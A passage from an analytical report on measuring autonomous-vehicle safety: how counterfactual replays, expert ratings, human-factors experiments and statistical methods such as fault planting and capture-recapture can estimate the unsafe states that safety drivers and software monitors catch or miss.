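Waymo's model gives each road user a single response to a given situation, while real people vary. If it models a driver as attentive, it misses a crash that would have happened only if that driver had been looking at a phone, and counts the takeover as harmless. Even small risks missed this way could add up. Schwall and colleagues found 27 simulated contacts and reported no contact in more than 99.9 percent of takeovers, so there were at least 27,000 takeovers, an average of at least one every 226 miles. If the takeovers scored as harmless carried an average contact risk of just one in 1,000, they would account for another 27 expected contacts, doubling the total.

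A simulation can also show a crash that would not have happened. In the one simulated head-on collision, a vehicle came toward the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane at night. Waymo assumed that the other driver was impaired or exhausted and would not have reacted, and the replay ended with a 29 mph impact against a stationary Waymo vehicle. A model that allowed the other driver to swerve might have produced no contact. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error and suggest assigning probabilities to the outcomes, but say they used the simpler method for transparency. In 2016, Waymo had already described a simulator that could create thousands of variations on a takeover with different timings, speeds and angles. The share of variations that end in contact would give an estimate of h for each takeover instead of a yes or no.

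The order of the steps also introduces a bias. The simulation applies the reaction model only after the simulated path overlaps a recorded one, so the model can remove a contact but never add one. Yet a recorded path may itself be a response to the takeover. If an oncoming motorist stopped because the safety driver swerved, the replay keeps the motorist stopped, even though the vehicle would not have swerved without the takeover.

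Schwall and colleagues argue that a replay is considerably more realistic than a scene invented from scratch, because it starts from a real scene and has to predict only a few seconds. The argument is strong for the vehicle, which is driven by its actual software, but weaker for the people around it. Crashes often begin with someone behaving unusually, which is when a model of normal reactions is least reliable.

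A more serious concern is that Waymo controls the simulator. It wrote the driving software, owns the reaction models and estimated the severities, and it benefits from a low count. Khan and colleagues found that Waymo also used simulation to decide which takeovers to report to California, so a simulator error could distort both the takeover count and the number of prevented crashes. To its credit, Waymo published descriptions of all 47 contacts, including trivial ones, and invited other researchers to review them. But hidden errors are most likely to be among the tens of thousands of takeovers that the simulator scored as harmless, which Waymo did not publish. An outside evaluator with access to the logs could replay a random sample of these using different reaction models. This would still miss dangerous moments when nobody took over, because each replay starts from a takeover.

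### Judging takeovers without a simulator

Smaller projects have used expert judgment. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous*, tested a Volkswagen van that ran on Autoware, an open-source driving system. Over four days in September 2025 the van covered 236 km of city streets, rural roads and highway, and humans took over 30 times, or once every 7.9 km. An expert annotator then studied the logs and assigned each takeover to one of five levels of criticality:

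| Level | Meaning | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | An accident was highly probable without the takeover | 13, together with the next level |
| Precautionary | The system misbehaved but would probably have recovered | |
| Regulatory violation | The van was about to break a traffic rule, with no immediate danger | 3 |
| Operational deadlock | The van had stopped safely but could not continue | 8 |
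| False positive | The van was driving safely and legally | 6 |

In five of the six false positives, the van was approaching an object it had already detected, and the safety driver apparently didn't trust the van to respond. The 13 cases in the top two levels were more alarming. Twice the van lost its connection to the steering during a maneuver and nearly hit the edge of the road. In eight cases the software lost track of an object that was still there, once a bus directly ahead.

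At most 13 of the 30 takeovers therefore prevented a probable crash, a precision of no more than 43 percent. In the three regulatory cases, the van misread a red light. An analyst with a lower threshold for an unsafe state might include these cases, which would raise the limit to 53 percent. Seegert and colleagues concede that the levels are subjective and suggest combining them with objective measures.

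Waymo's comparable figure is below 0.1 percent. Precision falls as unsafe states become rarer, and they were much rarer in Waymo's vehicles, so the difference does not mean that the van's safety drivers had better judgment. For the same reason, a precision measured on one vehicle cannot be applied to another.

One common objective measure is time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 meters behind another and closing at 10 meters per second has a time to collision of two seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) applied this measure to ordinary motorists using driver-assistance systems. The study began with 16,446 recorded takeovers and excluded those in which the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light, along with unclear cases. Of the remaining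 takeovers, 3,662 had a usable measurement and a speed above walking pace. In 142 of these (3.9 percent), the time to collision was under two seconds at some point in the five seconds after the system disengaged.

That is close to Google's 13 out of 341 only by coincidence, since Google estimated what would have happened without the human, while Wang and Zhou measured what happened with the human in control. If the driver brakes early, the time to collision stays high and a takeover that prevented a crash can look unnecessary, while late braking can make a mild situation look dangerous. In 78.5 percent of 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the one ahead, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before it. Wang and Zhou say that their observations do not establish how a conflict would have developed if the system had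 stayed on.

### A shortcut from takeovers to crashes

If nobody has replayed the takeovers, an analyst may be tempted to borrow a percentage. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, a preprint, assume that 2 to 8 percent of "critical" disengagements would have ended in a collision without the human. They apply this to a Waymo rate of one disengagement per 60,000 miles:

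60,000 / 0.08 = 750,000 miles per crash

60,000 / 0.02 = 3,000,000 miles per crash

This comes to between 0.3 and 1.3 crashes per million miles, which they compare favorably with 2.1 for human drivers.

The arithmetic is correct, but the range has no clear source. Chen and colleagues attribute it to replay data disclosed by Waymo and to "industry estimates", but they cite only a 2023 Waymo safety report, without a page or table. Schwall and colleagues, who do report Waymo's replays, give no such range. Google's 3.8 percent is within the range, but the 19 percent for driver-started takeovers is far above it. If 19 percent of takeovers prevented a crash, the same 60,000 miles per takeover would mean one crash per 318,000 miles, or 3.1 per million, which is worse than the human benchmark.

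The comparison would be unsound even if the percentage were well supported. Chen and colleagues state the range for critical disengagements but apply it to all reported disengagements. They also count only prevented crashes and leave out those that happened with the safety driver aboard, which makes the estimate too low. Another mismatch inflates the estimate, because the human benchmark covers crashes that the police recorded, while a simulated collision may be a bump at walking speed. More than half of Waymo's simulated contacts from 2019 were not expected to cause injury.

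The rate of one per 60,000 miles is doubtful too. Chen and colleagues divide 119 disengagements in 2023 by 7,139,492 miles, which they present as Waymo's test mileage in California. Elsewhere they cite a Waymo study of 7.14 million miles driven without a safety driver. The match suggests that they may have divided the takeovers by miles driven with no safety driver to take over. Waymo's rate in the latest California data, one disengagement per 19,234 miles, would convert to between 1.0 and 4.2 crashes per million miles, and the human benchmark is in the middle of that range.

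## How often do people and software monitors miss an unsafe state?

Counterfactual simulation cannot find unsafe states that nobody reacted to, so an analyst also needs the miss rate. A driver can miss an unsafe state by not noticing it, by seeing it but expecting the vehicle to deal with it, or by taking over too late to help. Of these, only the late takeovers appear in the vehicle's log, where they look like any other takeover.

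### Hazards that drivers never notice

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it rarely appears. Psychologists now call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, with luggage screening and mammography in mind.

*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) tested whether drivers miss more road hazards when hazards are rare. Licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 watched dashboard-camera clips online, each a third of a second long, and said whether the clip showed a hazard that would need an immediate response. The hazards included braking cars, pedestrians and animals. Each person did one session in which hazards were common and another in which they were rare.

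| Feedback to participants | Hazards, as share of clips | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 50% and 4% | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| After every clip, with a chance to correct the answer first | 50% and 4% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Only after a missed hazard | 50% and 4% | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| None | 50% and 4% | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| After every clip | 10% and 1% | 36.6% | 56.9% |

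The difference in the experiment without feedback was not statistically significant. In the last experiment, the researchers warned half of the participants about the effect and told them to watch for rare hazards, but this made no significant difference.

False alarms also fell when hazards were rare, from 8.6 to 1.4 percent in the first experiment. The participants could still tell hazards from ordinary scenes about as well as before, but they wanted more evidence to call something a hazard. A safety driver who changed in the same way would make fewer needless takeovers as well as fewer necessary ones, and both would lower the takeover count.

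These experiments were small, with 16 people in each of the first four and 32 in the last. In the last experiment's rare condition, each person was shown only five hazards. Judging a clip that lasts a third of a second is also very different from watching a situation develop through a windshield. But even a hazard in one clip out of 100 is very common by the standards of road testing. In the earlier example of a test vehicle, 10 seconds in 144 million were unsafe.

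*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* studied much rarer targets, using millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about screening luggage. Players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A game player has little to lose by missing a weapon, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to safety drivers.

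Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, tested whether drivers overlook only minor hazards. They combined the results for the road clips with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. People missed fewer of the hazards that looked more dangerous. But even for the most dangerous quarter, the share they missed at least doubled when hazards were rare, in the experiment that gave feedback after every clip. The paper's title slightly overstates the finding, because the effect in this quarter was not statistically significant in the other four experiments once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

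The formula hpt / s treats missed and caught unsafe states as equally dangerous. If drivers mostly miss the milder ones, the formula overestimates the residual risk, which would offset some of the error from fast-developing situations.

### Hazards that drivers see but leave to the vehicle

A driver can look straight at an obstacle and still not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The car ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explicitly told them the system's limits, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 39 percent) still crashed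 with their eyes on the object.

Victor and colleagues conclude that looking at a threat is not enough and that drivers must also understand that they need to act. A camera that tracks a safety driver's gaze would have detected nothing wrong with these drivers. The setting may have exaggerated the problem, since people on a test track may assume they will be kept safe, and a garbage bag poses little danger. But these drivers had only half an hour to build up trust, while a safety driver may spend weeks or months with a vehicle.

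Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied silent failures, in which the automation does not react properly to a hazard and gives no warning. Forty-eight drivers each supervised a car in a motion simulator through six such failures. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. Three-quarters of the drivers had a windshield display that showed what the system had detected, its planned path, or both.

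Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 failures covered by the results, or about 15 percent. The odds of a takeover were about 15 times higher by day than at night, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 40, and about nine times higher for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones. A test program's overall miss rate therefore depends heavily on how much of its driving is done at night.

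The 15 percent figure is probably too low for surprise failures. The drivers had practiced one failure beforehand and then met another every few minutes, so they knew what to expect.

### Takeovers that come too late

People are slower to respond to rare events, as well as more likely to miss them. Kosovicheva and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study in which drivers had to report every bus and motorcycle they saw, and took longer to report whichever type was uncommon. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people who heard a warning just as a hazard appeared responded in 0.28 seconds on average when every trial contained a hazard, and in 1.67 seconds when half did. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 15 meters in the extra time. This comparison probably overstates the effect of rarity, because the two figures come from separate experiments and people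 who know that a hazard is coming on every trial can just react to the sound.

Counting every takeover as a success hides this problem. In the silent-failure experiment, the simulator paused as soon as a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal past 10 percent of its travel. It then skipped the rest of the scene, as if the driver had avoided the hazard. Drivers took over an average of 1.1 seconds ahead (standard deviation 1.0 seconds).

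A car traveling at 50 km/h needs about 12 meters to stop under hard braking (8 meters per second squared). If the driver starts braking when the car is less than 0.87 seconds from a stationary obstacle at that speed, the car will hit it. Some of the 186 takeovers that Wang, He and colleagues counted as successful might therefore have ended in a collision, unless the driver could steer around the hazard.

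*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) provides the best-known figure on late takeovers. It uses written accounts to work out the order of events in 168 crashes that companies reported to California from 2015 to 2019. In every crash, the vehicle had been driving itself before the collision or a disengagement. A disengagement occurred in 41 of the crashes, and in 68 percent of those the next event was the collision.

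The sample contains only crashes and leaves out every takeover that worked, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of all takeovers come too late. "Next event" refers to the order of events in a written account, so the takeover may have come half a second or several seconds before the impact. In about half of the 41 cases, the next event was another road user hitting the test vehicle, which the safety driver may have had no way to prevent.

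Some of the takeovers may have contributed to the crashes. In 16 cases the test vehicle slowed, the driver took over, and another road user then hit it. A driver who brakes on taking over can surprise the driver behind. Companies attributed 19 of the 41 disengagements to precaution by the operator and 16 to a reckless road user. Two were planned as part of a test.

The share of all disengagements that ended in a crash is far smaller. Song and colleagues cite two earlier analyses of the California reports, which found shares of 0.8 percent for 2014 to 2016 and one in 178, or about 0.6 percent, for 2014 to 2017. In Google's replays, 3.8 percent of its reported takeovers had prevented a contact. If every disengagement that ended in a crash was a failed rescue, between one in eight and one in six of the takeovers made in response to a real danger came too late. This estimate is crude because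 it mixes companies and periods, and because some of the crashes were not failed rescues.

### How a better vehicle can make its supervisor worse

If drivers miss more unsafe states when those states are rarer, then a vehicle's miss rate can rise because the vehicle has improved. Suppose a new software version halves the number of unsafe states from 10 to 5 per million miles. The table compares two ways in which the driver's attention might slip, assuming that one in ten unsafe states would end in a crash if nobody stepped in:

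| Per million miles | Old version | New version, miss rate doubles | New version, number of misses doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Caught | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Missed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Crashes with the driver aboard | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Crashes if nobody supervised | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the vehicle becomes twice as safe. If the miss rate doubles, the supervised vehicle crashes as often as before, so testing is no safer for other road users. If the number of misses doubles, the tests become twice as dangerous, yet the number of necessary takeovers falls by two-thirds, which makes the vehicle look three times as safe.

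The experiments on rare hazards suggest a milder outcome. When hazards fell from 10 percent of clips to 1 percent, the miss rate rose by a factor of about 1.6. If a vehicle improved from 10 unsafe states per million miles to one, and the miss rate rose by the same factor, missed states would fall from 3.7 to 0.6 per million miles and caught ones from 6.3 to 0.4. Testing would become safer, but by less than the vehicle did. Necessary takeovers would fall by a factor of 15, so an analyst who relied on that count would overstate the tenfold improvement by about half.

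If misses doubled while unsafe states halved, something besides rarity would probably be wearing down the driver's attention. Plausible causes appear in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, which reviews evidence that people who supervise automation for long periods become complacent, turn to their phones or let their minds wander, and then need time to work out what is happening before they can respond. Koopman and Osyk's warning about supervisors applies here, and a company would need to remeasure its drivers' miss rate for each new version.

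### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself at night struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching television on her phone, as *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* recounts. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash gives the sequence of events:

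- 5.6 seconds before impact, the vehicle's radar detected Herzberg. Over the next few seconds the software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. It discarded her earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognized that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to stop the vehicle from braking hard for false alarms.
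- 0.2 seconds before impact, the delay ended and the software sounded an alert.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, the driver took the steering wheel. The vehicle was traveling at about 39 miles per hour.

The driver looked back at the road only about a second before the impact, too late to do much.

This crash involved both a takeover and a software alert, so a simple count would include two detections of the danger, one by the driver and one by the software. Both came far too late, so in the terms used here, both the driver and the software missed the unsafe state. Uber's one-second delay also shows that reducing false alarms can leave less time to respond to a real danger. The delay prevented some needless hard braking, but it used up most of the time that remained after the software recognized the danger.

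### How well software monitors detect danger

A software monitor estimates how likely trouble is and raises an alarm when the estimate passes a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more unsafe states but causes more false alarms, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

California's reports don't show how often people or software monitors miss an unsafe state. Automated driving systems initiated about 14 percent of the disengagements that Khan and colleagues examined, but they didn't necessarily catch 14 percent of unsafe states, because many of the human takeovers were precautionary. Google's 13 simulated contacts don't show how often either one misses an unsafe state, because Google apparently left the takeovers that the software started out of its replays.

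Public measurements exist for a related task, predicting when a driver will take over. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected recordings from ordinary motorists supervising driver-assistance systems. The test uses 162 hours of driving by 150 people, with 1,793 takeovers, over 92 percent of them started by the driver. A model uses five seconds of data from the car to predict whether the driver will take over in the next three seconds. With one false alarm allowed per hour, the best model predicted 28 percent of takeovers.

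Even this modest result depended mostly on detecting that the driver had started to act. Drivers brake, accelerate or steer before the system registers a takeover, and the model's data included those inputs. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed them and used only data from at least a second before the driver's action began, the best model caught at most 2 percent of takeovers at the same false-alarm rate. Its average precision, which summarizes precision across all possible thresholds, was 0.07, compared with 0.035 for random guessing. With the driver's inputs included, average precision was 0.51, compared with 0.12 for guessing.

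The researchers tried longer recordings, video and larger models without much success, and they suggest that the data contain little sign of what the driver is about to do. Better sensing of the driver, such as gaze tracking, might improve the predictions, but they would still be predictions of the driver's behavior, not of danger on the road.

A model that predicted takeovers perfectly would still be a poor detector of unsafe states, because it is trained with the driver's action as the correct answer. It would learn to raise an alarm for needless takeovers, such as one made to turn, and to raise none when the driver missed a real hazard but came to no harm.

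Unsafe states are also far rarer than takeovers. The motorists took over about 11 times per hour of driving, so a model that catches 28 percent of takeovers with one false alarm per hour is correct in about three of every four alarms. Suppose a monitor has the same catch rate and false alarm rate for unsafe states, in a test vehicle that enters an unsafe state five times per million miles. Over a million miles, or 40,000 hours at 25 miles per hour, it would catch 1.4 unsafe states and raise 40,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 29,000 would be real.

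### Why human and software misses coincide

A safety driver and a software monitor should catch more together than either would alone. If the driver misses 20 percent of unsafe states and the software misses 10 percent, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same one only 2 percent of the time. The misses are unlikely to be independent, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose that a fifth of unsafe states are hard:

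| Unsafe states | Share of total | Driver misses | Software misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 20% | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 10% | 6.5% |

The driver and the software each have the same overall miss rate as before, but the share of unsafe states that both miss is now 6.5 percent instead of 2 percent. Multiplying the two overall rates would understate that share by a factor of more than three.

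*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* found a similar pattern within individual people. Participants searched some displays twice. For one group of displays, they missed the same target both times in 12.8 percent of cases, compared with the 6.8 percent expected if each miss were due to chance, so some targets were evidently harder to find. A person and a machine don't have identical weaknesses, though. For example, lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light, can detect an object that a human cannot see in the dark.

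A parked van can hide a pedestrian from both the cameras and the driver. The software's design can also make both more likely to miss the same hazard. If one program detects objects for both the driving and the warning functions, an object it misses can put the vehicle on a dangerous path without triggering an alarm. The driver may then assume that the software has detected every hazard, and so be more likely to miss the object too.

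### Do safety drivers do better than study participants?

Most of the people in these experiments were ordinary motorists or online volunteers. Safety drivers are trained, and their job is to watch the road. They react quickly when the software alerts them. Song and colleagues cite analyses of California reports from 2015 to 2017 in which test drivers took an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds to assume control after an alert, compared with an average braking reaction time of 1.13 seconds for motorists. The companies measured the test drivers' times themselves. The figures cover only failures that the software detected, so they don't show how often a driver notices a danger without an alert.

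Waymo's 2019 results are closer to what an analyst needs. By the earlier estimate, its safety drivers prevented 84 percent of the contacts they had some chance of preventing. That is higher than the 72 percent of test-track drivers who did not crash while looking at the obstacle, and about the same as the 85 percent of silent failures in which simulator drivers took over. But the situations differed too much for the comparison to show whether training helped.

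The common instruction to take over at any doubt may help more than warnings do, because it should counteract the tendency to demand more evidence when hazards are rare. The clip experiments offer some support. Participants who received feedback only when they missed a hazard missed 25.6 percent of the rare ones, compared with 39.7 percent for those who were also told about their false alarms. The two conditions used separate groups of 16 people, so some of the gap may be due to chance. Still, if a company criticizes its drivers for needless takeovers, they could miss more real hazards.

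*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* compared people's driving on real roads with and without assistance and found that automation may cause less fatigue than some earlier research and online videos suggested. However, the participants were ordinary drivers, and an alert driver can still trust a vehicle too much.

Expertise does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, who added 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. In that setting, where cancers are rare, the radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read just those 100 cases, half of them cancers, they missed 12 percent of the cancers.

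A second person in the car could catch some of what the first one misses, though both would tend to overlook the same hard cases. Cameras facing the driver could detect phone use, but not the misplaced trust of the drivers at Volvo's test track. Direct measurements of how much either precaution lowers the miss rate are hard to find. Uber had used both, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the company had removed the second employee from its cars some months before the Tempe crash and that its managers rarely reviewed the driver video.

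## How can missed unsafe states be counted?

Laboratory experiments show that people miss rare hazards, but they don't measure the miss rate of a particular test program, with its own drivers, roads and vehicles. A company has to estimate that rate from its own operations, even though the missed events left no record. Fisheries scientists, factory inspectors and doctors have long faced the same problem, and most of the methods come from fields like theirs.

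### Planting faults

A company can create unsafe states on purpose and count how many its drivers miss. On a closed course, engineers could make the vehicle ignore a dummy pedestrian or drift toward a barrier, with a hidden override that stops it before it hits anything. Then

miss rate = faults not caught in time / faults planted.

When engineers introduce faults deliberately, they know when each one began, so they can count a late takeover as a miss. They don't need to know how common unsafe states are on the road. Volvo's test-track experiments used this approach with real cars, and the mammography study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe used it in a hospital.

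A test with few planted faults can't rule out a high miss rate. If drivers catch all 30 planted faults, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on their miss rate is still 9.5 percent. To show with the same confidence that drivers miss fewer than 1 percent, the company would have to plant about 300 faults and drivers would have to catch them all.

The uncertainty in the catch rate s has little effect on the formula hpt / s. Any value between 90.5 and 100 percent changes the residual risk by about a tenth at most, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. The effect is much larger on the limit from a crash-free record, 3 / [n(1 − s)]. Zero misses in 30 is compatible with a perfect driver (s = 1), and in that case the crash-free record sets no limit on the vehicle's own risk.

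Planting faults also makes drivers more alert. A vehicle that gets into five unsafe states per million miles has one about every 8,000 hours at 25 miles per hour. Planting one fault per eight-hour shift makes unsafe states about 1,000 times as common. In the experiments with road clips, making hazards ten times rarer multiplied the miss rate by about 1.6. If each of three tenfold reductions had that effect, a measured miss rate of 5 percent would correspond to about 20 percent in ordinary testing. That extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but the direction of the error is clear enough to treat the measured rate as a minimum. Planting faults much less often is impractical, since 300 faults at the natural rate would take 2.4 million hours.

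Airports can partly measure how often screeners miss weapons, because software can insert the image of a weapon into an X-ray of a real bag during ordinary work. The equivalent test on a public road would mean deliberately creating an unsafe state, which would put other people in danger.

Planted faults must also resemble real ones. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) discusses this problem for closed-course sensor tests. Such tests are fairly repeatable, but engineers must already know which conditions matter, such as snowfall, spray or lighting, and can cover only some of their interactions. Similarly, a driver who catches every planted fault may still miss a real one that the engineers didn't anticipate.

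Software monitors are easier to test this way because engineers can insert faults into recorded sensor data thousands of times without changing how the software responds. The faults still have to be realistic.

### Reviewing miles without takeovers

A company can also look for misses in its recordings. If people review a random share of the miles without takeovers, then

missed unsafe states ≈ misses found / share of those miles reviewed.

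This requires no assumption about what kinds of events drivers miss, but it does require a great deal of reviewing. The table uses the earlier example of 100 takeovers per million miles, of which 5 percent answered a real unsafe state:

| Driver and software catch | Missed per million miles | Miles per missed state | Miles for a 95% chance of finding one | Hours of driving to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
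| 20% | 20 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 6,000 |
| 50% | 5 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 24,000 |
| 95% | 0.26 | 3.8 million | 11.4 million | 456,000 |

For the most attentive drivers, the review would take one person about 228 years of full-time work at normal playback speed and would turn up about three events. Because such events are extremely rare, the reviewers would miss some too.

Companies therefore have software search the recordings first. *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) describes Waymo's process. Algorithms are set to catch as many real events as possible, which means they also flag many false alarms. Reviewers check a random sample of the flagged events, reject the obvious false alarms and pass the rest to more expert reviewers. To estimate the total, analysts divide the number of confirmed events by the share reviewed at each stage.

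Suppose the software flags 1,000 candidates. The first reviewers check 200 and pass on 20, and experts check 10 of those and confirm 2. The estimate is

2 × (20 / 10) × (1,000 / 200) = 20 events.

The estimator is unbiased, but here its estimate depends on two events. Waymo says its most important types of event are also very rare, with fewer than five to ten cases. In its simulations of rare events, 90 percent confidence intervals from two standard methods contained the true rate as little as 60 percent of the time when reviewers had checked few candidates. Intervals from a third method, which Waymo prefers for safety-critical events, contained it about 97 percent of the time but were up to three times as wide.

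Waymo's calculation assumes that the algorithms flag every real event. The paper acknowledges that this is very difficult to check, because it means finding a few misses in a huge amount of uneventful driving. The method therefore removes false alarms from the count but doesn't measure how many real events the algorithms missed.

Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. If doctors biopsy only patients whose screening test was positive, they can't find the cancers the test missed, so it appears to miss none. Checking a few of the other patients helps only if the analyst gives them the right weight. Suppose software divides a company's recordings into 1,000 flagged clips and a million unflagged ones. Reviewers check all the flagged clips and find 20 unsafe states, then check 1 percent of the unflagged clips and find one. That one miss represents about 100 in the full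 set, so the software caught about 20 of 120 unsafe states, or 17 percent. Without the weighting, the figure would be 20 of 21, or 95 percent. Because the weighted estimate depends on a single miss, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 89 percent.

*TensorBound* (2026), a study of bug reports in AI software, applied this correction to real data. Reviewers checked 600 reports that an initial filter had excluded and found four that belonged in the study. At that rate, the filter had wrongly excluded an estimated 45 or so reports and caught 264, or about 85 percent of those that belonged. Because the sample contained only four misses, the true percentage could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96. These misses were also common by road-testing standards, at one in every 150 excluded reports.

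The closest recent example from driving is a system that warns inattentive motorists. In *TriDrive*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people label moments from recorded drives by whether a warning was justified. It was justified in 63 of the 509 moments in the main test set, about one in eight. The researchers note that this set is enriched, so the system's 46 percent catch rate in a closely related test applies to the selected moments and might be very different in ordinary driving.

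### Comparing two detectors

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete counts. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and Lincoln independently devised it in 1930 to estimate waterfowl numbers.

Suppose that over a long test program the driver flags 40 unsafe states. Software that checks the logs afterwards flags 30, and 20 are on both lists. The software found half of the driver's 40. If it also finds half of all unsafe states, its 30 must be half of 60. In general, with a and b flagged by the two detectors and m by both,

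N = ab / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The lists contain 50 different unsafe states out of an estimated 60, so about 10 are on neither list. The overlap also gives an estimate of each detector's catch rate. The driver caught 20 of the 30 states on the software's list, or 67 percent, and the software caught 20 of the 40 on the driver's list, or 50 percent.

With counts this small, the 95 percent interval for the total is roughly 50 to 70, so the number that both missed could be anywhere from zero to about 20. Webster and Kemp found that widely used versions of the estimate are often too low and led to substantial errors in some published applications. Even these counts would take a lot of driving, since a vehicle that enters five unsafe states per million miles needs 12 million miles to enter 60.

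The lists must contain only real unsafe states. If half of the driver's 40 flags were needless and the software agreed with the other half, the estimate should have been 30 instead of 60. Counterfactual simulation can help remove the needless flags. The driver also must not hear the software's alerts during the drive, or the overlap will be too large. A takeover can cause the opposite problem by ending a dangerous situation before the software has enough evidence to flag it. The overlap is then too small and the estimate too high.

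The most serious error comes from unsafe states that neither the driver nor the software can detect, such as pedestrians hidden behind parked vans. If 40 of these were added to the example, the counts would stay at 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate would stay at 60. But the true total would be 100, and 50 would have been missed instead of 10.

Even a milder overlap in weaknesses can make the formula badly underestimate how many unsafe states escaped both the driver and the software, while its estimate of the total stays close. In the earlier example with easy and hard unsafe states, the driver missed 20 percent, the software missed 10 percent and both missed 6.5 percent. Out of 1,000 unsafe states, the driver would flag 800, the software 900 and both 765. The formula gives a total of 941, which is only 6 percent too low. But the two lists already contain 935 different states, so the estimated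 number that escaped both is 6, about a tenth of the true number, 65.

Engineers have good reason to expect a monitor to share blind spots with the system it checks. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) points out that a monitor simpler than the main perception system can detect only a subset of that system's errors. *Safe Perception* (2022) tested a monitor that used lidar data to find objects the main detector missed. It caught most of them, but the few it missed were all heavily hidden behind other things. The researchers judged those objects irrelevant to safety because they were not directly connected to the test vehicle, but in other traffic a hidden object could be a pedestrian about to step into the road.

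Capture-recapture is well established in other fields. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses its use when two inspectors look for product defects. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) draws on the same idea to audit official registries of rooftop solar panels. It uses a checked sample to correct for false alarms and misses in remote-sensing detections of panels, then compares the results with the registries. A test program could combine sampled review and capture-recapture in the same way, but published attempts to do this for takeovers are hard to find.

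### Learning error rates from redundant sensors

With three or more detectors, an analyst can estimate false alarms as well as misses. Cameras, radar and lidar often cover the same area. If two of them report an object and the third doesn't, the third has probably missed it. If only one reports an object, it may be a false alarm. *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) turns this reasoning into a statistical method that doesn't need a separate record of what was really there.

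The method records whether each sensor detects an object in a chosen area at each moment. Three sensors can produce eight combinations of results, and the frequencies of those combinations give seven independent numbers. If the sensors make errors independently, there are also seven unknowns: each sensor's detection rate and false-alarm rate, and how often an object is present. The seven numbers are just enough to solve for these, provided the sensors do better than chance. Two sensors give only three numbers for five unknowns, so capture-recapture has to assume that there are no false alarms.

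However, sensor errors are not independent, because conditions such as heavy rain can degrade several sensors at once. Berk and colleagues add unknowns to represent this dependence and estimate all the unknowns together using Bayesian statistics. They reported in 2018 that the method finds the correct error rates as long as the model describes the dependence adequately. Three sensors don't provide enough data to check whether it does. Four sensors supply 15 numbers, which allows some checking.

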